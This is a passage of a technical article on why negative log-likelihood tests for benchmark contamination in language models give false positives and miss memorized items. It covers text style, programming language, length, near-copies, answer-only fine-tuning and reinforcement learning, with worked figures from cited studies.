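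Only about a third of the flagged items were in the training data, and the test missed 22 or 23 of the 25 items the model had trained on. If the model had trained on 250 of the 500 items, the same test would have produced 25 true flags and 2.5 false ones, so 91% of its flags would have been correct. An experiment with equal numbers of seen and unseen items can therefore make a test look much more trustworthy than it would be in practice.

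The number of flags doesn't show whether the benchmark is contaminated either. The test would flag about seven items in this example, but it would flag five on average if the model had seen none of the 500. If false flags are independent, a clean benchmark would produce seven or more flags about 24% of the time.

For most pretraining data, plain NLL would probably find fewer than 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The next table converts the MMLU results of Wei, Li and colleagues into approximate detection rates and applies them to the same 25 items. The conversion makes the simplifying assumption that the NLLs of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

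| Copies of each seen item | AUROC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | about 1.3% | 0.3 | 4.75 | 7% |
| 16 | 0.720 | about 6.7% | 1.7 | 4.75 | 26% |
| 64 or more | 1.000 | nearly all | 25 | 4.75 | 84% |

Choosing items at random would be correct 5% of the time, so a flag is almost worthless with a single copy. Even when the separation looks perfect, about one flag in six is false, because the evaluator has accepted a 1% error rate on 475 unseen items. With an AUROC this close to 1, the evaluator could use a stricter cut-off and lose few true flags.

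All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the false-positive rate. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the cut-off was set using other models instead of labelled data from the tested one. They used image classifiers and a classifier of purchase records, not language models. The actual false-positive rates differed from the intended ones, and when members made up 10% or less of the records, the share of flags that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much less. In the example with 500 items, an evaluator who assumed a 1% rate would expect fewer than five false flags, but a true rate of 2% would produce 9.5 on average.

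## Which properties of a text lower the value without memorization?

A false-positive rate holds only for texts like those used to measure it. If an evaluator sets a cut-off on news articles and applies it to software licences, the test will flag many licences that the model never trained on, because licences are much easier to predict than news articles. Differences in date and topic cause this problem, as in WikiMIA, and so do differences in style, length and repetitiveness. Researchers have measured the effect of several of these properties on text that the model could not have memorized.

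### Familiar style

Text written by language models is especially easy for a language model to predict. A model generates text from tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own output has a low NLL even if it was never published. Other models are trained on much the same web text and generate similar text, so their output tends to have a low NLL under the model too.

In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured this with GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. They took Wikipedia texts that were in the Pile (members) and others that were not (non-members), then replaced each non-member with a machine-written continuation of its first 30 tokens. The continuations were new, so a score that detects membership should still have ranked the members as more likely to be training data. The values below are AUROCs.

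| Author of the non-members | Average NLL | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference model | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

An AUROC of 0.198 means that the unseen Llama text had a lower NLL than the real member in about 80% of pairs. Subtracting a reference model's NLL largely corrected this error for text by Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, presumably because the reference model also assigned that text a low NLL. It did not help with GPT-Neo's own output, which GPT-Neo predicts better than any other model does.

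The zlib score seems to be immune, and Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that compression may be a more robust adjustment, but the results give some reason for doubt. With the same members, the zlib score's AUROC was 0.958 when the non-members were continuations by Llama 2 7B and 0.623 when they were written by humans. The score must therefore have picked up some difference between the groups other than membership. The continuations may have been shorter or more repetitive than the members. Either would give them a smaller compressed size, and dividing by a smaller number makes a text look less member-like.

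A better likelihood-based score may still not separate training data from machine-written text. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that the same metric is asymptotically optimal for recognizing both. Among the methods they tested, a detector of machine-written text did best at both tasks.

Machine-written controls make a human-written benchmark look less familiar than it should, which may be why the LLaMA models in the *Skywork* comparison had a slightly lower NLL on GPT-4's imitations than on the real GSM8K problems. Conversely, a machine-written benchmark will look memorized if the controls are human-written. An evaluator can check for this by having the same generator write new items from the same instructions. If the new items have an equally low NLL, the low value comes from the generator's style.

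### Well-represented languages and domains

Models also predict text better in the languages, formats and subjects they have trained on most. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that CodeParrot, a model trained only on Python, had a perplexity of 2.95 on a set of Python files and 19.91 on a set of PHP files. GPT-Neo 2.7B had perplexities of 3.00 and 3.61 on the same sets. Since the two sets were about equally hard for GPT-Neo, most of CodeParrot's gap must come from its lack of training on PHP.

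*XREPOTEST*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows how easy it is to misread such differences (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026). It contains 3,642 functions from public code repositories in five programming languages, and the task is to write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a function works. The repositories already contain tests, so a model might have memorized them. To estimate that risk, the researchers computed the perplexity of the existing tests and of three older benchmarks under two code models.

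| Text | Yi-Coder-9B | Codestral-22B |
|---|---|---|
| Go tests | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Julia tests | 4.51 | 4.40 |
| PHP tests | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| Rust tests | 5.78 | 6.11 |
| Ruby tests | 26.94 | 32.74 |
| HumanEval | 1.95 | 3.07 |
| McEval | 2.74 | 2.91 |
| TestGenEval | 5.44 | 6.92 |

Le Quang and colleagues describe the values for all five languages as high and infer that the models have not memorized the tests and that the risk of leakage is therefore low. They also take the Ruby result as a sign that the models trained on much less Ruby test code.

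A perplexity of 3.5 doesn't show that the model trained on these Go tests, because there is no estimate of what the perplexity would have been without that training. The value would be very low for a page of a new novel, but it could be ordinary for Go tests, which repeat the same few constructions. The older benchmarks can't serve as a baseline because they differ from the new one in programming language and in the kind of code.

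An average can also conceal memorization of some of the tests. Yi-Coder's perplexity of 3.76 on Go is an average NLL of 1.32 nats per token. Suppose the tests were equally long and the model had memorized a tenth of them almost perfectly, with an average of 0.1 nats. The rest would need to average only 1.46 nats, a perplexity of 4.3, to produce the same overall figure. Nothing in the table rules this out. The repositories are also popular, each with at least 500 stars on GitHub, and include the search tool ripgrep and the website generator Hugo. Code models train heavily on GitHub, so at least some of these tests were probably in their training data.

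The Ruby result is real but hard to interpret, because perplexity differs between programming languages even for files that a model has not trained on. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, scored 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects with 18 models. They chose projects under copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay open, because the developers of StarCoder 2, one of the 18 models, reported leaving such files out of its training data. Strongly typed languages, which are strict about what kind of data each variable can hold, had lower perplexity than dynamically typed ones, and scripting languages had higher perplexity. For a given model, the ranking of languages was largely the same on a second collection of code.

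Given that pattern, a somewhat higher value for Ruby is unsurprising, but PHP and Julia are also dynamically typed, and their tests had low perplexity. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Ruby's perplexity was only about 1.5 times Go's under the PolyCoder model, and both languages had a very low perplexity of 1.39 under OpenAI's Codex. The gap of seven to nine times in *XREPOTEST* therefore suggests something particular to its Ruby tests. Ruby programmers often write tests as short blocks inside a longer description of what the code should do, so extracting the tests one by one may have removed the context that makes them predictable. Scoring whole files would test this guess.

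It would be much better to compare the old tests with tests that developers added to the same repositories after the models were trained. A perplexity of 27 on the old Ruby tests and 45 on the new ones would be some evidence of memorization, even though 27 is high. If the perplexity were 3.8 on both old and new Go tests, that low value would not be evidence of memorization.

### Tokenization and general ability

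In comparisons between models, differences in tokenization can also affect the result, because splitting a text into more tokens lowers its perplexity even if the summed NLL stays the same. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* avoids this by dividing every model's summed NLL by the same number, the count of code tokens from a program that splits code according to the grammar of its language.

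Models also differ in how well they predict text in general. With the shared count, GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, had a lower perplexity than GPT-Neo 2.7B in all eleven programming languages tested. Perplexity fell from 3.69 to 2.37 in C and from 2.49 to 2.12 in C#. An improvement in every language most likely reflects general ability, although larger models also memorize more. A model's advantage on a benchmark is evidence of memorization only if it is larger than the model's advantage on similar unseen text.

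By that standard, the HumanEval results are the most suspicious in the *XREPOTEST* table. Yi-Coder's average NLL on HumanEval is 0.45 nats per token lower than Codestral's, compared with 0.06 on McEval and 0.24 on TestGenEval. Yi-Coder might have trained on HumanEval or on more short Python exercises than Codestral did, or the two tokenizers might differ more on this kind of code.

### Common phrases, names and quotations

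Common phrases lower NLL because the model has seen them in many other texts. Tiwari and colleagues designed their ratio to detect this. For a continuation s with the true opening o, and c random openings q from the training data, it is

$$\text{prior-aware ratio}(s)=\frac{p(s\mid o)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}p(s\mid q_i)}$$

Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.1 after "The murder was committed by", and gives an obscure name the same probability after the opening of an obscure article. Both names have a summed NLL of 2.3 nats. Suppose also that, after random openings, "John Doe" has an average probability of one in 100,000 and the obscure name one in a trillion. The ratio of 0.1 to the average probability is then 10,000 for "John Doe" and 100 billion for the obscure name.

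In their main experiments, Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 random openings and counted a continuation as memorized only if it passed two thresholds. Its probability after the true opening had to exceed 1% for four-token names or 0.01% for 50-token passages, and its ratio had to exceed the average ratio for a list of stock sentences, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". By this test, 55% to 90% of supposedly memorized sequences were merely common, with the highest share among the four-token names. "Saginaw Bay" and "Leon Jaworski", a Watergate prosecutor, had low scores, while "Autonomie Club" had one of the highest. Even in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the Pile, about 40% looked common.

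These percentages depend on a threshold that does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The ratio's correlation with counterfactual memorization is 0.71, which accounts for only about half of the variation. To measure counterfactual memorization, the researchers deleted only the pairing of opening and name before retraining and left the name's other occurrences in place. This definition is sensible for a benchmark item, where the question is usually whether the model has learned the specific sentence, not just the name.

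The ratio is easy to apply to benchmarks. An evaluator can compare the probability of a question's second half given its own first half with the average probability of that second half given the first halves of other questions in the same benchmark. This discounts the benchmark's stock phrases as well as common expressions.

A new text can also have a lower NLL because it quotes older ones. Cooper and colleagues needed to compare *The Hunger Games* with a similar novel that Llama 3.1 could not have trained on. They chose *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book in the series, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The model predicted some of the quoted passages very well, so the researchers removed them before using the book as a baseline. Reading-comprehension tests have the same weakness if their passages come from Wikipedia. In the token-by-token NLL, a quotation usually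 appears as a run of values near zero with ordinary values on either side, and a web search for the text of that run can find its source.

### Repetition and predictable patterns

A model can predict a sentence very accurately if the same sentence appears earlier in the text. If a sentence has an average NLL of 2.0 nats per token the first time and 0.1 each time it recurs, a text of five copies averages 0.48 nats per token. In ordinary prose, an average that low would raise strong suspicion of memorization.

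Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme case of copying by asking the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages back to them. Given 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 unseen ones, it reproduced both kinds at the same rate, since it only had to copy. Less obvious copying can affect real tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression test, which looks for a prompt shorter than the text it produces, succeeds on a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues got the same result for Llama 2 13B with a remark of similar length made by the basketball player Jalen Brunson in 2026, years after the model was trained. They note that penalizing prompts for reusing words from the target would affect the Brunson result but not the Gretzky one.

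*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the training text that the Pythia models could reproduce into three groups. It counts a sequence as memorized if a model, given the sequence's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

| Group | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | at least 6 copies in the training data | licences, religious texts, standard web page text |
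| Reconstruction | a repeating or steadily increasing pattern | "Go Go Go", numbered lists |
| Recollection | neither of these | rarer text |

Reconstruction is the clearest case of a low value without memorization, since a model can continue a numbered list it has never seen. Recited text is different because the model did learn it from its training data. Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the code in the third group, recollection, also followed patterns, but not the two kinds their rules could recognize.

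In the Pythia models, the number of reconstructed sequences hardly grew with model size, so the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was already almost as good at continuing simple patterns as the largest. Recollected sequences, however, grew from 4.5% of all memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion parameters. If a tiny model from the same family also gives a passage a very low NLL, the passage probably follows a pattern.

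The other check is how predictable the opening is. In the first and third groups, hard-to-predict openings were strongly associated with memorization, perhaps because a rare opening has only one continuation in the training data. Reconstruction did not show this strong association. An item is therefore more suspicious if its first half has a high NLL and its second half a very low one than if it is easy to predict throughout.

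For widely copied text, however, a low NLL is a poor guide even to whether the model can recite it. Among sequences with about six copies in the training data, those that the largest model could reproduce had very different perplexities from those it couldn't, but among sequences with many more copies, the two groups had almost the same perplexities.

### Length

Averaging stops summed NLL from growing with length but leaves another problem, because an average over a few tokens is noisy. If the NLLs of single tokens have a standard deviation of σ and are independent, then for a text of n tokens,

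$$\text{standard deviation of the sum}=\sigma\sqrt{n},\qquad \text{standard deviation of the average}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A text has to be four times as long to halve the noise in its average negative log-likelihood. The table assumes that unseen texts have a mean of 2.0 nats per token and a standard deviation of 2.5, and that the test flags any text with an average below 1.5. The last column uses a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for the shortest texts.

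| Tokens | Expected sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the average | Unseen texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 40 | 80 | 15.8 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 160 | 320 | 31.6 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 640 | 1,280 | 63.2 | 0.10 | almost none |

The same cut-off therefore has a false-positive rate of 26% for ten-token questions and less than 1% for long ones. Real averages vary more than this, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and some texts are harder throughout. Short texts also tend to have higher averages, since a larger share of their tokens come near the beginning, where the model has little context. An evaluator needs unseen texts of the same length to measure the combined effect.

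### How much text is left to complete

Length has a similar effect on completion tests, in which a model receives the first part of a benchmark question and has to produce the rest. These tests don't require token probabilities, but their pass-or-fail result is closely related to NLL. A model that always picks the most probable token reproduces the remainder exactly if every true token is its first choice. This is guaranteed if the remainder has a probability above 50% (a summed NLL below 0.69 nats), because each token must then have a probability above 50% too. A short remainder is easier to reproduce because fewer tokens have to be the first choice. If the true token is the first choice 90% of the time, independently at each step, the model will reproduce 5 tokens 59% of the time and 25 tokens only 7% of the time.

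In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven open-weight models the first 60% of the words of each problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems. The main test flagged a problem if the model's continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A stricter test required an exact match. The table gives the percentage of problems flagged by ROUGE-L for four of the models.

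| Model | All problems | At most 8 words left | At least 25 words left | Flagged for this model but not for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

For each of the seven models, 49% to 73% of the flags came from problems with at most eight words left, which made up only 36% of the benchmark. Some of these flags could still reflect memorization, so Anand also tested the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. With 60% of each AIME problem as the opening, ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of the problems on average, and exact match flagged none. With 80% as the opening, exact match flagged 8.6%, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. AIME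 problems often end with a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after an 80% opening.

House style seems to explain only a minority of these false positives, even though some stock phrases are very common. "Express your answer as a common fraction", for example, occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If stock endings were the main cause, the continuations should have matched those almost as well as the real ending. Stock endings explained only 21% of the flags on MATH-500, and Anand had predicted at least 30%.

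Most of the short endings that were still flagged were flagged because the opening of the problem determined how it would end, for example by defining a quantity that the last few words asked for. Comparing a continuation with those of other problems can't detect this, and neither can Tiwari and colleagues' ratio. A more direct check is to change a detail in the opening that the ending depends on, such as the variable names. If the model predicts the new ending just as well, it is predicting the ending from the context.

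Other models provide another check, because most capable models should be able to complete an ending that follows from its opening. The last column of the table counts a flag only if the continuations of models from other families typically had a ROUGE-L below 0.5. This removed most of the flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its remaining share was also fairly stable, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% for openings of 40%, 60% and 80%, while its raw share rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. A signal that hardly depends on how much text is left to complete is more likely to be memorization. But this method will miss problems that several families have memorized, just as subtracting the NLL of a contaminated reference model does.

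Anand also looked for contamination that the completion test misses. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. The fine-tuned model, however, had almost no flags left after the comparison with other model families. It may have kept some benefit from the contamination and lost only the ability to recite the problems, but Anand does not claim to have proved this.

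For Olmo 3, ROUGE-L did not flag problems more often when they were likely to be in the training data. Anand searched for a 15-word run from each problem in the web collection DCLM-baseline and in the full training data of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. ROUGE-L flagged 1 of the 28 problems found in DCLM-baseline and 16 of the 163 found in neither. These numbers are small, and the search did not cover Olmo 3's own training data, but the result fits the view that most of these flags come from predictable endings.

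### Near-copies

Near-copies of an item in the training data can lower its negative log-likelihood even if the model never trained on the item itself. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, a new model still completed about 40% of the sequences that they had deleted from the training data. They took a few of these completed sequences at random, searched the original training data for text within 20 single-character edits of each, and found near-copies of every one. A model retrained after they also deleted partial matches could still complete about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

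Near-copies are especially common in text that people paste and slightly adapt. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a model of about a billion parameters, and many of the memorized sequences it found were software licences and other standard text. Deleting exact copies would not remove a copyright notice that differs from the others only in its year.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They took three texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in the models' training data and created as many as 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced every second token with a random one, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on versions with half of the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text word for word.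 A search of the fine-tuning data for runs of words from the original would have found almost nothing. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train on a benchmark while reporting no overlap with it.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that models can reproduce text without having memorized it. They count a near-copy of a training text as a member, so in their view a model that completes it has memorized it. They criticize Liu and colleagues for not removing near-copies from the sequences they treated as unseen. This objection is fair for the 40% figure but weaker for the 1% figure, for which Liu and colleagues did delete partial matches. Liu and colleagues also partly agree with Cooper and colleagues. They describe many of the completed sequences as members under a different definition, and they mainly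 object to defining membership by exact matching.

A benchmark item can therefore have a low NLL even if a search of the training data doesn't find its exact wording. If near-copies lowered the value, the model did not train on this exact text, but the benchmark may still be contaminated, since an altered test item in the training data also counts as contamination. It then matters how the copies differ from the item. A version of the baker problem that changes only Marta's name reveals the answer. A version that changes the numbers is closer to legitimate practice, but it could lower the NLL of the question almost as much.

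## When does a memorized item show an ordinary value?

A model can learn the answer to a test item in training and still give the item's text an ordinary NLL. Often this happens because the training data contained only one or two copies of the item, too few to lower its NLL detectably. But even heavy training on an item may have little effect on the NLL of its exact wording, because the training targeted other tokens or used a different wording. In reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed text for the model to fit.

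### Training on the answers alone

Pretraining lowers the NLL of all the tokens in a document. Instruction tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model on example requests and responses, usually counts only the response. For a question q with an answer of m tokens, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The question appears only as context, so this training does not directly make it more predictable. Its NLL may still change, because the same parameters produce every prediction, but there is no particular reason for it to fall more than the NLL of a similar unseen question.

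In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) demonstrated this with a score that uses only the question. The score is low if the question's cumulative log-probability soon levels off, which happens when the first few words make the rest easy to predict. They treat a score below 1 as a sign of contamination because that cut-off worked in almost all their experiments.

Their test items were seven new versions of puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test known for its question about the price of a bat and a ball. They fine-tuned Llama 1 7B, which is older than the new puzzles, on 52,000 ordinary instructions. In three of the four runs, they added the puzzles, and the model trained on each puzzle 30 times.

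| Part of the puzzles that training targeted | Does the score flag the questions? | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Ordinary |
| Question and answer | Yes | High |
| Answer only | No | High |
| Question only | Yes | No improvement |

Training on questions and answers lowered the average score from 2.98 to −0.83. After training on the answers alone, the model had memorized the answers, but the questions still scored like unfamiliar text. Seven puzzles with 30 repetitions can't show how common this is, but the explanation applies to any fine-tuning that leaves the question out of the loss.

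### Which tokens to score

An evaluator who suspects contamination during fine-tuning should compute the NLL of the answer given the question and report it separately from the NLL of the question. This can work well if the answer is a worked solution. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) included 64 MATH-500 problems in the fine-tuning data of Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. The NLL of the reference solutions distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.491 before fine-tuning, 0.661 after one pass through the data and 0.908 after two.

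A short answer is much harder to interpret, because skill alone can make a model confident in it. This problem also affected CDD, which looks for nearly identical answers. Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on data that included 100 copies each of 100 MMLU test questions. CDD flagged these questions, but it also flagged questions that were not in the training data, and it flagged questions for a control model that had trained on none of them, because a capable model keeps choosing the same letter whether or not it has seen the question. The question-based score was over 98% accurate, although 100 copies of each question make memorization easy to detect.

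A low NLL is less ambiguous for a worked solution than for a single letter, because even a model that can solve the problem is unlikely to phrase the steps exactly as the reference solution does. If the answer is only a letter, the evaluator needs to compare the published questions with new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose the correct letter has an average NLL of 0.05 nats on the published questions. An average of 0.06 on the new ones would suggest skill, whereas 0.70 would be hard to explain without some form of contamination.

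Negative results on both a question-based test and an answer-based test do not establish that an item is clean, although Yax and colleagues suggest that this is a reasonable conclusion. They did not test their score on models trained on altered questions, and reinforcement learning can also leave both kinds of test near chance.

### Altered copies

A model may have trained on a paraphrase or translation of a test item, or on another problem with the same solution. According to *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), this can happen when a dishonest developer rewords a benchmark to avoid detection, or when a model trains on similar problems written by another model or on web discussions that restate the questions. *LogitTrace* (2025) notes that likelihood can be useful evidence when the training text and the test item share much of their wording, but that this evidence is fragile when the item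 has been rephrased or translated.

Suppose the training data contains the baker problem only in German. Marta's name and the numbers are the same in both languages, but most of the other tokens differ. If training lowers the NLL of four tokens in the English question by 1 nat each and leaves the other 56 unchanged, the question's average falls by only 0.07 nats per token. The answer is 42 in both languages, so its NLL might fall from 3.0 nats to 0.1.

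Training on an altered copy of a question would lower the original's NLL more if the copy kept more of the wording. Liu and colleagues' models, for example, could complete a text after fine-tuning on versions of it with half of the tokens replaced.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3. These are examples worded differently from a test item but close enough in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for texts similar in meaning to test items, then used language models to judge the closest matches.

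They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in their CodeForces test set. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP result is partly due to how basic the exercises are. One is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain a function that does this.

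To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or altered copies of half the items in each benchmark, along with worked reasoning for them, and then tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. The ranges cover different ways of altering the items.

| Benchmark | Copies in the training data | Accuracy on the copied half | Accuracy on the other half |
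|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0% before) | exact | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| | altered | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (36.9% before) | exact | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| | altered | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP (46.4% before) | exact | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| | altered | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, altered copies helped about as much as exact ones. The model improved equally on the other half of the benchmark, so it seems to have learned how to solve MuSR problems rather than the answers to particular ones. A test that uses the rest of the benchmark as its control could easily miss this, because the control items would have become easier too. On ZebraLogic, altered copies did not help much, and some combinations of changes made the model worse.

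Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a lower dose, based on their estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They added four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR problems to a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, all three models they tested were 10 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the other half of MuSR than after clean training. However, Olmo 3 showed no clear difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

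These experiments measured accuracy, so they show that a model can learn from altered copies but not how much the NLL of the original items falls. Spiesberger and colleagues expect memorization tests to miss most of the effect because these tests typically depend on string matching. They are plausibly right about distant rewordings but probably wrong about copies that keep most of the text.

Altered copies also defeat a more rigorous likelihood test, which uses the order of a benchmark's items. A model that has never trained on the benchmark file should not systematically predict the items better in their published order than in a shuffled one. If it does, the evaluator can calculate how likely the difference would be by chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test detects only training on the file as a whole, so it misses paraphrases, files in a different format and items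 that entered the training data one at a time.

### Traces that fade and return

The effect of training on an exact text may fade as training continues. Lesci and colleagues could no longer detect an average effect for many groups of texts by the end of the first pass through the training data. However, the model may still retain a few texts in a group that shows no detectable average effect.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed individual passages through the training of Pythia 1B. They chose hard-to-compress passages that the model had trained on once, gave it 32 tokens from each, and compared its next 64 with the original. Some passages seemed forgotten at training step 10,000, when the model's output needed more than 50 edits to match the original. Within the next 10,000 steps, the model could reproduce them with fewer than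 10 errors, although it had not trained on them again.

The researchers then returned to the earlier version of the model and added a little random noise to its parameters. They did this 200 times and kept the output closest to the original text. This recovered many of the apparently forgotten passages, but not passages the model had never seen or those that never reappeared during the period studied. Generating 200 continuations at each of several levels of randomness, without changing the parameters, did not recover the apparently forgotten passages.

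In this case, NLL was more sensitive than verbatim recall. The recoverable passages had a much lower average NLL than the others even when the model could not reproduce them.

The passages may have been easier to predict from the start, though. The published examples are a chat bot's standard reply in Spanish and a website disclaimer, and both probably have near-copies elsewhere. Duan, Khona and colleagues checked for other training texts with a match of at least 30 tokens, but shorter overlaps could also have helped the model predict the passages. Choosing passages because the model later reproduced them favours predictable text, and comparing them with arbitrary unseen passages does not correct for this.

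Older experiments showed that NLL can also worsen while recall holds steady. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) paused the training of several models, trained them once on a special batch of held-out Wikipedia text, and then resumed ordinary training. They measured recall as the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. Recall fell quickly and then stabilized, at a higher level in larger models. In many of the experiments, the perplexity of the special batch kept rising after that.

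A memorized passage can have an ordinary NLL because recall under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, depends only on which token ranks first. Suppose a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, and further training lowers these to 0.6. The average NLL rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats per token, and the perplexity from 1.11 to 1.67. Greedy decoding will still reproduce the whole passage, but sampling from the model's full predictions will do so only about once in 120 billion attempts.

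The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining recall was due to the special batch, because a model can predict many tokens of unseen Wikipedia text correctly. The models also made many passes through a fairly small dataset of 103 million tokens. This can cause overfitting, which raises perplexity on text outside the regular training data, whether or not the model once trained on that text.

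### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use a benchmark item without training the model to predict any of the item's text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers of reasoning models often use, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful answers more probable and the others less so.

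In a common method called GRPO, each answer's weight depends on how its reward compares with the others. If the model writes G answers y₁, …, y_G to question q and their rewards r have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the basic update, without some refinements, is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla\log p(y_i\mid q)$$

Suppose the model tries the baker problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer has a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The benchmark's reference solution does not appear in the formula, and the question appears only as context. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the item has no effect on that update.

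Dai and colleagues tested this on the same model and problems they had used for fine-tuning. They mixed the 64 MATH-500 problems into a set of 640 for reinforcement learning, and chose problems that the model got right only some of the time. The AUROC for the NLL of the reference solutions was 0.491 before training and 0.494 after. Min-K% was no better, at 0.500.

A test of memorization takes a low NLL as evidence, but the NLL of the solutions rose by 0.56 nats per token for the problems in the training data, probably because the model now wrote its own solutions differently. It rose by almost the same amount for the held-out problems, with a difference of less than 0.01 nats, compared with 0.16 nats after ordinary fine-tuning.

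The model's accuracy on the two sets of problems did diverge, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on those in the training data and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap of 8.2 percentage points runs from 0.8 to 15.9, so the evidence for a real difference is modest. More than half of the increase in the gap came from the drop in accuracy on the held-out problems.

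Such contamination also happens by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in the reinforcement learning data of Olmo 3, whose developers had reported results on that benchmark. The developers have since corrected the error. Anyone could find the copies because the data was public. If the data had been secret, the NLL of the puzzles might have given no sign of contamination.

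Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, built a set of experiments called RL-MIA to compare detection methods. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of two years of the AIME to about 46,000 other problems, and used the other 15 from each year as non-members. They did the same with 50 members and 50 non-members for each of two types of logic puzzle, knights-and-knaves and Boolean satisfiability (SAT).

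They also proposed a method called Self-Critique. The model answers a problem, then looks at its first answer and tries to solve the problem a different way. The method compares the model's token-by-token entropy in the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, it treats the problem as contaminated, on the theory that reinforcement learning has locked the model into one way of solving it.

The values in the table are AUROCs. Tao and colleagues adapted the older methods to reflect what reinforcement learning changes, so they computed perplexity on the model's own answer instead of the benchmark text.

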